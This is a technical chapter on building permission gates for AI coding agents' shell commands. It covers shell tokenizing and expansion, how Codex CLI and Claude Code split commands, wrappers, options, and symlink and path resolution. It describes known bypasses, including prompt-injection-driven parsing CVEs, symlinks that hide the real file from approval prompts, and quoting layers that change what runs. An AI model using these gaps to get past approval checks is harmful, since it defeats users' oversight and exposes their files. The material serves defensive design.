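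Jing wrote 61 test cases with expected verdicts and froze the list. The gate gave the expected verdict in every case, with and without declared objects. Jing also wrote the rules, so this is weak evidence of how the gate handles commands Jing did not think of.

The older Windows cases were a harder test, and 216 of them could be written as Linux commands. Jing expected no false allows but found 30. Nine came from mistakes in translating the cases, and in another 11 the attack was in a document or script that the translated command only referred to. In the remaining ten, the Windows system protected things by name or allow list, while the Linux gate judged them by zone. Jing considers only these ten possible blind spots in the gate. They show that a rule protecting every version-control folder by name has no equivalent under resolved zones unless the designer adds names to the model.

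Jing also ran a mutation test, which measures whether a set of tests would notice a defect. It involved altering the gate in 50 ways and running the test cases on each altered version. They detected 46 of the 50, counting a change in the verdict or in the stated reason. Three alterations escaped because no case covered them:

- The list of privileged tools lacked `su`, which switches to another user's account.
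- The gate chose a path's zone by the shortest matching folder instead of the longest.
- The gate did not follow symbolic links in the paths that an agent declared.

The fourth alteration removed the gate's check on wildcard expansion, so detecting it depended on which files were on the disk. Deleting one decoy file raised the score to 47. A mutation test mainly assesses the tests, and they could still miss a defect that Jing never thought to introduce.

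In the last experiment, Jing connected the gate to the component that executes commands and ran 65 scripts, 57 harmful and eight benign. The gate received the contents of each script because the command that started it would have shown only a file name. Jing compared the file system before and after each run to see which scripts had an effect.

| What could block a payload | Harmful payloads with an observed effect | Benign payloads blocked |
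|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 0 |
| A deny verdict | 0 | 0 |
| A deny or ask verdict | 0 | 8 |
| A deny or ask verdict, without the test scaffolding | 0 | 0 |
| AppArmor instead of the gate | 8 | 0 |

Enforcing deny verdicts reduced the escapes from 25 to zero, and all eight benign payloads ran. The gate returned "ask" for every benign payload, but only because the test generator had put comments and standard lines around the real commands. An unattended deployment that treats "ask" as a refusal would have blocked all eight. Removing the added lines before the check solved the problem.

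The count of 25 effects is slightly too low because the comparison did not cover the folder holding the experiment's own log, and two payloads that tampered with that log also succeeded without the gate. AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program can access, failed to prevent eight of the 25 effects under a profile with the same policy. A profile that permits writing to an area can't also block a command that destroys that area's contents.

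### What the realiser still has to parse

As Jing says, the gate never parses shell syntax, but when an agent sends a string, the realiser has to parse it first. It must find where each command ends, handle quotation marks, expand variables and wildcards, and identify which words are paths. For a copy command, it must also tell the source from the destination. If it can't reliably list the resulting actions, as with pipelines and nested commands, it marks the line as undecidable.

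Several of the faults Jing found were in this step. In one, two parts of the system followed different conventions for quotation marks, so some text was neither split into commands nor judged. In another, when Bash could not parse a command, the realiser ignored the error and passed on an empty argument list, so the gate found no target to deny. Jing changed the realiser to report a failed parse as an error, which leads to a refusal.

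A third fault appeared when Jing relaxed a rule that escalated every action without a file target, in order to spare programs that only print text. The rule had also been catching commands whose targets the realiser had failed to find, so one recursive delete that had previously been sent for review was now allowed. Jing then kept escalating any command with an argument that looked like a path. A gate on structured actions should therefore distinguish a command that has no target from one for which the realiser found no target, since the second may still have one.

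Structured intents avoid the shell's grammar, but both ends must still interpret the fields the same way. At one point, the component that built actions from strings and the one that built them from intents assigned different roles to the same field, so the same request received opposite verdicts depending on whether it arrived as a string or an intent.

Even when the realiser works correctly, the gate represents only files and programs, so it cannot capture the effect of a network request. An action with no file target may still send data to another machine. The gate also checks each command separately, so it does not account for variables set by earlier commands. In its manual mode, Claude Code partly addresses this second problem by asking before it runs any command that sets certain special variables, such as the search path, even if the rest of the command only reads.

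## Splitting a shell command into the commands it contains

A gate has to find each program call in a shell line before it can apply its rules to that call. The ordinary line below changes to a folder of documents, searches its Markdown files for the words "TO DO", stops the search if it takes more than 30 seconds, and saves the results one folder up.

`cd docs && timeout 30 grep -n "TO DO" *.md > ../todo.txt`

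Bash processes a command line in a fixed order. A gate that has only the text can repeat the early steps, but the later ones depend on files, variables and programs that the text names but doesn't contain.

### The shell's processing order

POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems that The Open Group (2024) publishes, defines a shell language that Bash implements and extends. Under the standard, a shell first breaks its input into tokens, which are words and operators such as `&&`. It then uses the grammar to group the tokens into commands. Only after that does it expand the words, in four stages:

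1. It replaces variables with their values, nested commands (written `$(...)`) with their output, arithmetic with its result, and `~` with a home folder.
2. It splits the results into separate words.
3. It replaces wildcards with the names of matching files.
4. It removes the quotation marks.

Finally, the shell carries out any redirections and starts the program.

| Step | In the example line | What the text may not show |
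|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Nine words and two operators | Aliases, which are user-defined names for pieces of command text |
| Grammar | Two simple commands joined by `&&` | Nothing, if the tokens are right and the gate uses the shell's own grammar |
| Variables, nested commands, arithmetic | None | The values and the output |
| Word splitting | None | The expanded text and the separator characters in force |
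| Wildcards | `*.md` becomes a list of files | Which files exist at that moment |
| Quote removal | `"TO DO"` becomes `TO DO` | Nothing |
| Redirection | Bash opens `../todo.txt` | Where the path leads |
| Execution | `cd` runs, then `timeout` | Which program a name refers to, and whether earlier commands succeed |

Word splitting applies only to the results of expansions outside double quotation marks. If the variable `f` contains `my notes.txt`, then `cat $f` passes two file names to `cat`, and `cat "$f"` passes one. The separators are spaces, tabs and line breaks by default, but the `IFS` variable can change them.

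The shell looks for operators before it expands anything, so an `&&` or `>` inside a variable's value stays ordinary text. The standard also forbids the shell from expanding variables or nested commands in a nested command's output. A gate that tokenizes and parses a line correctly can therefore list the commands written in it, including those inside `$(...)`, even when it can't determine all their arguments. The built-in command `eval` is an exception. It joins its arguments into a new line and processes that line from the start, so the gate would need the expanded arguments before it could list the commands in that line.

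A program's name can also come from an expansion. The shell expands the first word that is neither a variable assignment nor a redirection, and if the expansion leaves nothing, it moves on to the next word. When the first word contains a variable, the text alone doesn't show which word names the program. A gate can avoid this problem by escalating any command whose name isn't plain text.

### The example line, split by hand

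The space in `"TO DO"` doesn't end the word because it is inside quotation marks, which stay in the token until the last stage of expansion. The `30` is a separate word. If a number came right before a `>`, with no space between them, it would be part of the redirection and specify which of the program's output streams to redirect.

The grammar then divides the eleven tokens at `&&`, and the redirection belongs to the command that contains it.

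| | Before `&&` | After `&&` |
|---|---|---|
| Variable assignments | None | None |
| Words | `cd`, `docs` | `timeout`, `30`, `grep`, `-n`, `"TO DO"`, `*.md` |
| Redirections | None | Output to `../todo.txt` |
| Runs | Always | Only if `cd docs` succeeds |

To turn the words after `&&` into an argument list, the gate needs the names of the Markdown files. It must look for them in `docs`, even though the agent is still in the parent folder when the gate runs. Under the standard, a shell expands a command after `&&` only if it executes that command, so Bash doesn't search for matching files until it has changed to `docs`. If `docs` contains `guide.md` and `setup.md`, the list is `timeout`, `30`, `grep`, `-n`, `TO DO`, `guide.md`, `setup.md`.

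The same applies to the redirection. If the agent starts in `/home/ana/project`, Bash writes to `/home/ana/project/todo.txt`. A gate that ignored the `cd` would resolve the path to `/home/ana/todo.txt`, which is outside the project, and might refuse a harmless command. With other folders, the same mistake could make it allow a command it should refuse.

In this line, Bash itself opens `todo.txt` before it starts `timeout`, and the `>` erases the file's contents even if `grep` then finds nothing. A gate that keeps only the program calls would class the line as a search, so a gate has to store each redirection with its command and check the target separately. It also has to recognize `timeout` as a wrapper around `grep`.

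### When text alone cannot settle the tokens

GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the Bash manual, places alias expansion in the step that breaks input into words and operators. The shell processes an alias's text as if it had read it from the input, so an alias can introduce an operator or keyword and change how the rest of the line divides.

This makes the general problem unsolvable. *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017) shows why with a six-line script that runs a program and, depending on whether it succeeds, defines an alias that stands for either `ls` or nothing. The last line begins with the alias, followed by `for`, which is the name of a file to list if the alias stands for `ls` and the start of a loop if it stands for nothing. A parser would have to know whether an arbitrary program succeeds, which no algorithm can determine in every case.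 The difficulty disappears if scripts define aliases only at the top level, outside structures such as `if`.

Under the standard, a shell also executes each complete command before it tokenizes the next, so an earlier command can change how the shell interprets a later one.

Bash ignores aliases by default when another program passes it a command to run, and the gate can escalate a line that defines one. The builder must still check how the harness starts the shell. For example, the `-l` in `bash -lc` makes Bash read the user's startup files first, and these can define functions and change shell options.

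Even without aliases, the type of a token depends on its position. `for` is a keyword at the start of a command but an ordinary argument in `ls for`. `CC=gcc make` sets a variable for `make`, while `make CC=gcc` passes it an argument. In most programming languages, a lexer can produce the tokens and a separate parser can apply the grammar, but a shell lexer needs information from the parser. Jeannerod and his co-authors solved this with speculative parsing. Their parser first treats any word that could be a keyword as a keyword. If that causes a syntax error, the parser returns to its earlier state and treats the word as ordinary text.

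*Morbig*, by Régis-Gianas, Treinen and Jeannerod, describes a free software program that parses POSIX scripts into a syntax tree without executing them. They copied the grammar rules directly from the POSIX standard and needed about 250 more lines of code for the special cases. By their count, Bash has roughly 5,000 such lines, and its grammar is entirely different from the standard's.

In the 2017 study, Jeannerod and colleagues' parser handled 99.88% of 31,521 scripts that run when someone installs, upgrades or removes a package on Debian Linux. It took 12 milliseconds per script on average, which is fast enough for a policy check. They caution that a successful parse doesn't prove the syntax tree is correct. They also excluded 296 scripts written for Bash, the shell that agents use most often.

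The hard features were rare. Only two of the scripts defined an alias, both at the top level, and 30 used `eval`. A gate that escalated both features would hardly ever have interrupted the people who maintain these scripts. Commands that an agent composes on the spot may differ, but everyday development work doesn't obviously call for either feature.

Expansion is harder to avoid because it can require running commands. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) presents Smoosh, a mathematical definition of the shell that also works as a shell, and describes expansion and execution as mutually recursive. To expand a word that contains a nested command, the shell must execute that command, which in turn requires expanding the command's own words. A static parser can find the nested command and its words, but it can't produce the command's output without running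 it. People misjudge expansion too. Greenberg and Blatt mention a script belonging to the game store Steam that wiped users' hard drives because its author had misunderstood expansion.

Smoosh can also run against a simulated operating system. The simulation tracks the names of files and folders, so Smoosh can expand wildcards, but it does not store file contents and can't run external programs. A gate could use the same method to work out the file names in the example line. Like any other static tool, though, it couldn't fully expand a line that inserts the output of `git`.

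Different shells can handle the same command differently. On 418 tests from the official POSIX suite, dash (a small shell that Debian and Ubuntu use for system scripts) failed 20 and mksh failed 35. Bash failed four in its strict POSIX mode and eight in its normal mode. These counts are out of date because they are for the versions in Debian 9, but the cause of the differences remains. Greenberg and Blatt found 70 places where the 2017 edition of POSIX leaves shell behavior "unspecified" and 17 where it leaves it "undefined", so two shells can behave differently and both conform. A gate therefore needs a parser that matches the shell and mode that the harness uses.

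### Choosing a parser

Regular expressions are easy to use, but they can't split every shell command correctly. A pattern that cuts a line at every `&&` would also cut `grep -n "this && that" notes.txt`, where `&&` is part of the search text. A more careful pattern can skip quoted text, but shell quotation nests. In `echo "Folder: $(basename "$(pwd)")"`, the second quotation mark opens a new string inside the nested command instead of closing the first. As with SQL, a regular expression can't follow nesting of arbitrary depth.

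A tokenizer such as Python's `shlex` module handles simple quotation and returns a flat list of words. In its usual mode it removes the quotation marks, so `*.md` and `"*.md"` come out the same although Bash expands only the first. Bash keeps track of which characters were quoted even after removing the marks, because later steps may depend on it. A flat list also doesn't show which commands belong to a loop or a group. An early version of Codex CLI worked from a flat list of words and operators. To compensate, it approved a line only if every operator was on an approved list and it recognized every segment between operators as safe.

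Tree-sitter-bash is a full Bash grammar for Tree-sitter, a parser generator that code editors use for syntax highlighting. Its parser returns a tree of commands, words, redirections and nested commands, which is what a gate needs. Because editors have to display half-typed code, Tree-sitter marks the parts it can't parse as errors and parses the rest. A tree that contains an error is therefore only a guess at the command's structure, and the gate should escalate.

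A tree without errors can still be wrong, because the tree-sitter-bash grammar was written separately from Bash. Li traced mismatches in two agents' checks to a defect in tree-sitter-bash itself. Sharing a popular parser saves work and gets faults fixed sooner, but it also gives several products the same fault at once.

A checker could also use the shell's own parser. Smoosh takes its parser from dash through a library called libdash, which removes most of the risk of disagreeing with dash about the grammar. It could still disagree with Bash, because dash lacks common extensions such as `[[` tests. The parser also has trouble with multibyte characters. And because it is written in C, Greenberg and Blatt warn of possible memory errors or security vulnerabilities, which would be a problem in a component that processes text an attacker may have influenced.

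The safest choice is to accept only a small subset of Bash, perhaps plain words, ordinary quotation marks and three or four operators. The builder then has to show agreement with Bash only for those constructions. Li's design, ShellPlan, takes this approach. The drawback is many more prompts, because agents often use wildcards, variables and redirections.

### How Codex splits a line

Codex CLI follows the subset approach and splits only chains of plain-word commands joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. It parses the chain with Tree-sitter and accepts the tree only if it has no errors and contains only permitted node types. In OpenAI's example, a rule that allows `git add` doesn't approve a line that then deletes files, because Codex evaluates the deletion separately.

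The example line fails this test twice, because it contains a wildcard and a redirection. Codex would treat it as a single call to Bash with the script as one opaque argument:

`["bash", "-lc", "cd docs && timeout 30 grep -n ..."]`

Nested commands and control structures such as `if` and `for` have the same effect. The line `cd docs && grep -n TODO guide.md` does qualify for splitting, so a developer who has allowed both commands could run it without a prompt.

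This design can't misread a redirection because it doesn't parse redirections. However, Codex applies every rule to the opaque call, so neither an allow rule nor a rule that forbids a program matches commands inside such a script. Only Codex's handling of unmatched commands and its sandbox can protect against these lines. The sandbox is especially important because "allow" in a Codex rule lets a command run outside it. OpenAI describes the rules as experimental.

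### How Claude Code splits a line

Claude Code tries to interpret more of the shell language. According to Anthropic's documentation, it recognizes `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `|&`, `&` and line breaks as separators. A compound line runs without a prompt only if every part matches an allow rule or is a command Claude Code already treats as read-only. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches it.

Deny and ask rules also apply to commands inside parentheses, nested commands and loop bodies. An ask rule for `git clean`, which deletes files Git doesn't track, still causes a prompt when the command appears inside a quoted argument to `echo`. Codex's rules would not apply inside that argument.

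In the example line, Claude Code would separate `cd docs` from the rest and ignore `timeout 30`. Its read-only list includes `grep` and `cd` into a folder inside the working area, so the search needs no approval, but the redirection might. Claude Code checks the redirection's target against its file rules and asks for approval if it can't determine which folder the path starts from after the `cd`. It also requires approval for an output target that contains a wildcard. This is sensible because shells differ in whether they expand wildcards there. Under POSIX, non-interactive shells must not expand them and interactive shells may, while Bash in its normal mode does.

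Claude Code handles uncertainty differently for allow rules and deny rules. It treats a line that ends in `&&` as unparseable and doesn't split it for allow rules, so a rule allowing `npm` commands wouldn't approve `npm test &&`. Commands over 10,000 characters always cause a prompt because they are too long for its analysis to parse. A gate needs some limit on length, because a very long command could otherwise exhaust the time or memory available for the check.

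When a user permanently approves a compound command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. For example, approving `git status && npm test` saves a rule for `npm test` that applies whatever comes before it. A rule for the whole string would apply only to that exact combination, so a slightly different line would cause another prompt.

The additional parsing spares users some prompts but leaves more room for error. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) describes a command parsing error that made it possible to bypass Claude Code's confirmation prompt. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.20. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) describes parsing errors related to word splitting and short command-line options, which affected the check for read-only commands. Version 1.0.93 fixes them. According to both advisories, reliable exploitation required getting untrusted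 content into the model's context, as prompt injection does.

The shell performs word splitting during expansion, after it has tokenized and parsed the line. A gate can therefore divide a line into the right commands and still get a command's arguments wrong. This is a strong reason for a subset parser to exclude unquoted variables, even though they are harmless in most lines.

### Layers that change the quotation marks

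A correct split helps only if the shell receives the text that the gate split. Between the two there may be a layer that places the command inside another command, for instance to run it in a container or on a remote machine. Suppose such a layer puts the example line between double quotation marks and doesn't escape the ones already there:

`bash -c "cd docs && timeout 30 grep -n "TO DO" *.md > ../todo.txt"`

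The quotation mark before `TO` now ends the quoted text. The inner shell receives `cd docs && timeout 30 grep -n TO`, and the outer shell passes everything from `DO` onward as a separate argument that the inner shell doesn't execute. `grep` has no files to search, so it waits for input, possibly until the 30-second timeout. A gate that had checked the model's line would have approved a file search and a write to `todo.txt`, neither of which happened.

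*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage such a layer can do. Models had to complete each of 56 small tasks, such as writing an exact piece of text to a file, with one Bash command. A quarter of the tasks were harmless controls, and the rest contained quotation marks, wildcards, line breaks or other text that is easy to mangle. The researchers ran each command directly and again inside an unescaped `bash -c "..."`, and checked the exact state of the files afterward.

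Across the eight model configurations compared this way, the success rate fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. GPT-5.6-sol dropped from 94.6% to 30.4%. Of 415 commands that worked when run directly, 123 still worked with the extra layer. Success rates on the control tasks also fell, by 28.6 to 57.1 points, because models put dollar signs and double quotation marks in ordinary commands. Each command was identical in both runs, so the models can't have caused the difference.

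A harness might not detect these failures, because between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failing runs returned the exit code for success. ShellCheck, a widely used tool that checks shell scripts for mistakes, flagged only 34.6% of the commands that failed solely because of the added layer. Those commands were well formed, but the layer inserted them incorrectly.

The first obvious repair, escaping the command at the point of insertion, made all 448 runs match the result of running the command directly. The second, saving the command as a temporary script and running that, did the same. The 33 commands that had failed when run directly still failed, as they should, because neither repair changes what the model wrote.

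The benchmark doesn't measure how common unescaped layers are, because Li, Zhang and their co-authors added this one on purpose, but they found that a real SSH connection caused almost identical losses. Pasting commands unescaped into JSON, the format in which models usually send tool calls, had a similar effect, lowering success by 51.8 to 66.1 points. Using a correct JSON library caused no loss.

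Telling the model about the layer fixes the problem less reliably. One sentence explaining that the command would go inside double quotation marks recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points for six of the eight configurations and nothing for the other two. Those six also began to write commands that worked worse without the layer. This could be a problem for a gate, because a command written for a wrapper means something different when the gate parses it as an ordinary line.

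Li and colleagues also examined the code of six agent systems and found that they pass commands on in different ways. Codex passes the string to a shell as a single argument. Terminal-Bench types it into an interactive shell, where Bash expands aliases by default. OpenHands splits it into an argument list and starts the program without a shell, so no shell can parse the command differently from its tokenizer. A gate's builder has to trace the path a command takes before choosing a parser, then either place the check after the last layer that changes the text or make sure every later layer escapes it properly.

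If the harness writes the temporary script from text that the gate has already checked, using a script doesn't weaken the check. But agents that run into quoting errors often write and run such scripts themselves, and then the gate may receive only `bash fix.sh`.

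## Identifying the program, its options and the files it touches

After the gate splits `cd docs && timeout 30 grep -n "TO DO" *.md > ../todo.txt` into two simple commands, it still can't apply rules about programs and files. The second command begins with `timeout` rather than `grep`. The gate has to work out which folder `../todo.txt` is relative to before it can identify the file, and the text doesn't mark `TO DO` as a search pattern or `*.md` as a set of files to read.

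To supply this information, the gate removes the wrapper, finds the program, interprets its options and resolves its paths. If the agent starts in `/home/ana/project` and `docs` is an ordinary folder, the first command becomes a change of folder to `/home/ana/project/docs`. The second becomes this canonical record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Runs | Only if the change of folder succeeds |
| Working folder | `/home/ana/project/docs` |
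| Wrapper | Time limit of 30 seconds |
| Variable assignments | None |
| Program | `/usr/bin/grep` |
| Options | Print line numbers |
| Search pattern | `TO DO` |
| Files read | Names matching `*.md` in the working folder, unresolved |
| File written | `/home/ana/project/todo.txt`, replacing any earlier contents |

The model could also have written the line this way, and the record would be the same:

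`cd ./docs && timeout 30s /usr/bin/grep --line-number 'TO DO' *.md > /home/ana/project/todo.txt`

Most rows of the record depend on a choice that the gate's builder has to make.

### Wrappers and leading assignments

The gate can safely set `timeout` aside, because a time limit doesn't change which files `grep` can open. But the gate has to parse `timeout`'s own arguments correctly to find the program that follows them. In `timeout -k 5 30 grep`, the 5 belongs to `-k`, which sets a grace period, and the 30 is the time limit. A gate that treats the 5 as the time limit will identify `30` as the program.

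Claude Code removes certain wrappers from commands, and users can't change which ones. Anthropic lists them as `timeout`, `time`, `nice`, `nohup` and `stdbuf`, the shell builtins `command` and `builtin`, and `noglob` from the zsh shell. Most of these affect only timing, priority or buffering. Claude Code doesn't remove `command` from `command -v`, because `command -v` looks up a program without running it.

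It also removes `xargs` if `xargs` has no options of its own. Unlike the others, `xargs` adds arguments that it reads from its input, often another program's output. The gate can identify the inner program but not those arguments, so it should mark them as unresolved in the record.

A gate shouldn't remove a wrapper that changes what the inner command's words refer to. For example, `docker exec` runs a program inside a container, which has its own files, so a path in the inner command refers to the container's files rather than the developer's. Claude Code leaves `docker exec` and similar runners in place. A rule that allows such a runner followed by a wildcard covers every program the runner can start, so Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each combination of runner and inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`. For `watch`, `flock` and a few other wrappers, a rule ending in a wildcard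 is never enough, and the developer has to approve the exact command.

Variable assignments at the start of a command need a similar list. A variable that sets the time zone usually changes only how a program displays dates, while others can make it load extra code or start a helper. ShellPlan, Li's design for a gate, accepts only locale, time zone and display variables. Claude Code's allow rules are somewhat broader. For example, a rule for `npm test` also covers `NODE_ENV=test npm test`. `NODE_ENV` doesn't name a program to run, but many JavaScript projects use it to choose their settings, including which database to connect to, so whether it is safe depends on the project as well as the variable.

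### Finding the executable

Bash checks its functions and built-in commands before it searches for a program file. In the example, however, `timeout` starts `grep`, and `timeout` finds programs only through the search path. For the same reason, `echo` runs a command built into Bash, while `timeout 5 echo` runs a separate program of that name. The gate therefore has to look up a command's name the same way as the program that will start the command.

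If the search path contains a relative folder, the program it resolves to can depend on the working folder, and a file named `grep` in a repository could run instead of the system's tool. In Docs.rs' *agcodex-execpolicy 0.1.0*, the published policy code of a Codex offshoot, an approved call can include a list of fixed paths to try first because, according to the code, `/bin/ls` is harder to compromise than whichever `ls` is on the user's search path. The code that starts the program may ignore the list, though, which would remove this protection.

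Fixed paths are inconvenient on machines that keep their tools elsewhere, such as Macs with the Homebrew package manager. A gate can instead accept any program the search path finds, as long as the file is outside the project. This works for `grep` but not for the formatters and test tools that many projects install in a subfolder. Those programs come with the project, so the policy has to treat them as project code.

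### Reading the options

A program receives its arguments as a list of strings and interprets them itself. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for working out what commands do, points out that commands have no typed interface. In a typed programming language, a function can require a whole number and reject text. Each command-line program instead checks its own arguments and has no standard way to report invalid ones.

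GNU's `grep`, the usual version on Linux, treats all of these as the same request:

- `grep -i -n TODO notes.txt`
- `grep -in TODO notes.txt`
- `grep --ignore-case --line-number TODO notes.txt`
- `grep --ignore-c --line-n TODO notes.txt`
- `grep TODO notes.txt -in`

The second bundles two short options, and the fourth abbreviates two long ones. To interpret a bundle, the gate needs a list of the options that take a value. `-in` consists of two options, but `-en` is the single option `-e` with the value `n`, because `-e` takes a search pattern. An abbreviation works only if no other option begins the same way, so its meaning can change when a new version of the program adds one. Escalating abbreviations and letting the model write the option in full is simpler than keeping a list of options for every installed version.

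These conventions aren't universal. `find` reads `-name` as one option, not as four single-letter options. Git accepts some options before its subcommand. In `git -C docs log`, the subcommand `log` is the fourth word, and `-C docs` changes the folder Git works in. In OpenAI's example, a Codex rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed change on GitHub, doesn't match if an option comes before `view`.

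### Why the program's name is not enough

`find docs -name '*.md'` lists the Markdown files under `docs`. With `-delete` at the end, the same command removes them. Claude Code therefore treats `find` as read-only except when it deletes files, writes files or runs other programs. An allow rule for `find` followed by a wildcard doesn't cover those uses.

A command that only reads can still do harm. `ps` lists running programs, and one of its options also prints their environment variables, which often contain passwords. Claude Code asks before running `ps` with an argument that could act as that option. According to Anthropic, the check did not cover forms written with a hyphen until version 2.1.290.

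Claude Code's default list of safe commands was too broad in versions before 1.0.4, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an August 2025 entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The list allowed a file to be read and its contents sent over the network without the user's confirmation. As with Claude Code's parsing errors, reliable exploitation depended on untrusted content reaching the model. GitHub scored the severity at 7.1 out of 10, and Anthropic has since forced versions older than 1.0.24 to update.

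NVD files the case under command injection, but its description attributes the problem to the list and mentions no parsing error. A gate that split and parsed every command perfectly would have the same problem with that list. A default list also affects people who have never written a rule, so its author should be stricter than a developer who knows the project. Because the harm here came from sending data, the record for a program that can use the network should include the destination as well as the files.

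### Forbidden options and permitted options

To handle options, a builder can either approve a program by name and list the options that need a prompt, or write a utility specification, which lists only what is permitted.

A list of forbidden options is shorter and causes fewer prompts, but like any deny list, it lets a harmful option through if the author forgets it or a later version of the program adds it. Mistral Vibe has hand-written guards for 15 programs, and Li found that it still allowed 20 of 55 commands in which a permitted utility had a prohibited effect. Forgetting an option in a utility specification causes a needless prompt instead.

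The code published by Docs.rs contains short specifications of this kind. The `cp` specification, for copying files, accepts three spellings of the option to include subfolders, then one or more files to read, then one file to write. The `head` specification accepts `-n` and `-c`, each followed by a positive whole number. A specification can also include examples that must pass or fail. For instance, `cat` with no file name must fail because it would wait for input, and so must `cat -l`, which locks a file.

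The role a specification assigns to an argument can depend on what is on the disk. `cp notes.txt backup.txt` normally writes to `backup.txt`, but if `backup.txt` is a folder, the command writes to `backup.txt/notes.txt`.

Codex had specifications like these before it adopted rules that match only the start of an argument list. The newer rules are much easier to write, since a user can allow a command without listing its options, but they don't describe what the remaining arguments do.

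Writing specifications takes time. Two experts on Lamprou's team spent more than 200 person-hours studying the documentation of 120 commands to find a set of argument types that would suit most commands. They settled on paths, whole numbers, single characters, choices from a fixed list, and free text, with a fallback for anything else.

Caruca generates command specifications automatically. A language model translates a command's manual into a list of options, operands and types. Caruca then runs the command many times in a sandbox, with different options and different files on the disk, and records what it reads, writes and deletes. For `rm`, which deletes files, it generates 8,749,056 combinations. Lamprou and colleagues could compare Caruca's specifications with earlier hand-written ones for 60 commands, and 59 were correct. In a separate test on 120 commands, the language model got 99.7%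 of flags, options and arguments right.

Lamprou and colleagues built Caruca for tools that speed up scripts or find bugs in them, and a gate has to be more cautious than those tools. By default, Caruca tries at most four options at once, since 99.998% of the calls in a large collection of GitHub scripts use no more than that, but an attacker can use five. It also doesn't vary environment variables. A gate could still use Caruca's results if it escalated every combination that Caruca hadn't tried, and if someone checked the options marked as harmless.

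### Working folders and wildcards

The working folder in the record is reliable because `&&` prevents the search from running if `cd docs` fails. With a semicolon, `grep` would run either way, and `../todo.txt` could refer to either of two files. Claude Code prompts for such unclear redirections unless the only target is `/dev/null`, which discards whatever a program writes to it and is the same from every folder. Bash's `CDPATH` variable lists other places to look for `docs`, so a gate has to make sure it is unset or take it into account.

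The gate could look up the Markdown files in `docs` and put their names in the record, but the folder's contents might change before Bash expands the wildcard. If the record leaves the wildcard unresolved, the verdict has to be right for every name that could match. This is practical with `grep` because the wildcard pattern contains no slash, so every match is a name in `docs`, and GNU `grep` has no option that writes a file or starts another program. A file whose name begins with a hyphen could still act as an option and change the search. Writing `./*.md` prevents this by making every name begin with `./`.

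Claude Code makes a similar distinction. It doesn't prompt for an unquoted wildcard with `ls` or `wc`, whose options are all read-only, but it does with `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git`.

The unresolved entry limits the names that `grep` receives, but not the files it opens, because one of the names could be a symbolic link to a file outside the project.

### Resolving a path

To resolve a relative path, the gate first joins it to the working folder at the time the command runs. From `/home/ana/project/docs`, `../todo.txt` becomes `/home/ana/project/docs/../todo.txt`. The gate must then follow the path one part at a time, as the operating system does, and replace each symbolic link with its destination before applying the next `..`. Simply cancelling `docs` against the `..` is correct only if `docs` is an ordinary folder. If `docs` is a symbolic link to `/srv/shared/manuals`, the operating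 system goes up from the real folder, and Bash writes to `/srv/shared/todo.txt`.

The gate then checks whether the resulting path lies in a permitted folder. It has to compare whole folder names, because `/home/ana/project-old` begins with `/home/ana/project` but is a different folder. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* records an early fault in Claude Code's research preview that could allow unauthorized access to files because the tool matched prefixes instead of canonical paths.

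If `todo.txt` doesn't exist yet, the gate can resolve the folder that will contain it and add the file name. It must first check that the name is unused, because a symbolic link can point to a file that doesn't exist, and writing through the link creates that file wherever the link points. Some paths can't be resolved, for example when two links point to each other. Claude Code's file tools refuse to read or write those paths.

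Whether letter case matters in a file name depends on the file system. Macs and Windows PCs normally ignore case and Linux normally doesn't, but a Linux machine can have a case-insensitive drive attached. If a gate can't determine whether a file system ignores case, it can ignore case for deny rules and respect it for allow rules. The worst result is then an unnecessary prompt or refusal.

Hard links are harder for the gate to resolve than symbolic links. A symbolic link contains a path that the gate can follow, but a hard link is a second name for the same file. Neither name is the original, and resolving one doesn't lead to the other. The operating system counts each file's names, and ShellPlan refuses to write by redirection to an existing file with more than one. This can cause false alarms in JavaScript projects, because the package manager pnpm uses hard links to share one copy of a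 library among several projects. The alarm would be partly justified, since editing the file in one project changes it in the others. Git repositories can carry symbolic links but not hard links, so someone who controls only a repository's contents can use only symbolic links, which the gate can follow.

Claude Code also checks the target of an output redirection against a set of protected paths and the agent's working folders. A rule that allows a command doesn't allow it to redirect output to any file. A target that begins with `~` always needs approval, while targets that don't save output to a file, such as `/dev/null`, need no check. Programs can also write to files named in their arguments. From version 2.1.269, Claude Code checks the files named in the arguments of `tee`, which copies its input to them.

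### Two paths for one file

After the gate resolves a path, it has both the requested path and the resolved path to the same file, and the policy may treat them differently. Claude Code's file tools check both. An allow rule applies only if both paths match, while a deny rule applies if either does. In Anthropic's example, a user allows reading in a project and denies reading in `~/.ssh`, which holds the keys for logging in to other machines. The project contains a link named `key` that leads to a private key in `~/.ssh`. The allow rule doesn't apply to the link because the resolved path is outside the project, and Claude Code blocks the read because that path matches the deny rule.

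Because of this asymmetry, Claude Code may ask about a file that the developer meant to allow. This can happen when the developer reaches the project through a link elsewhere in the home folder, because the resolved path then matches the allow rule but the requested path doesn't.

OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025) records that Claude Code once failed to account for symbolic links when it checked deny rules, a fault of low severity. A gate has to resolve the paths in its policy as well as those in the request, because rules can contain links too. On a Mac, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, and before Claude Code version 2.1.268 a deny rule written for `/etc` didn't protect a file requested through `/private/etc`.

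### What the person approving can see

When a gate escalates a request, a person decides based on what the prompt shows. *GhostApproval*, a July 2026 report from the security company Wiz, describes how six coding assistants mishandled symbolic links. A repository can contain a link that looks like an ordinary project file but points to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's machine. The assistants followed such links when writing files, and several showed only the link's name when asking for approval. In some tests the model identified the real file in its reasoning, but the prompt didn't show it. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote the file first and offered to undo the change afterward, and Augment didn't ask at all.

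| Product | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Fixed in May 2026 |
| Google Antigravity | Fixed in May 2026 |
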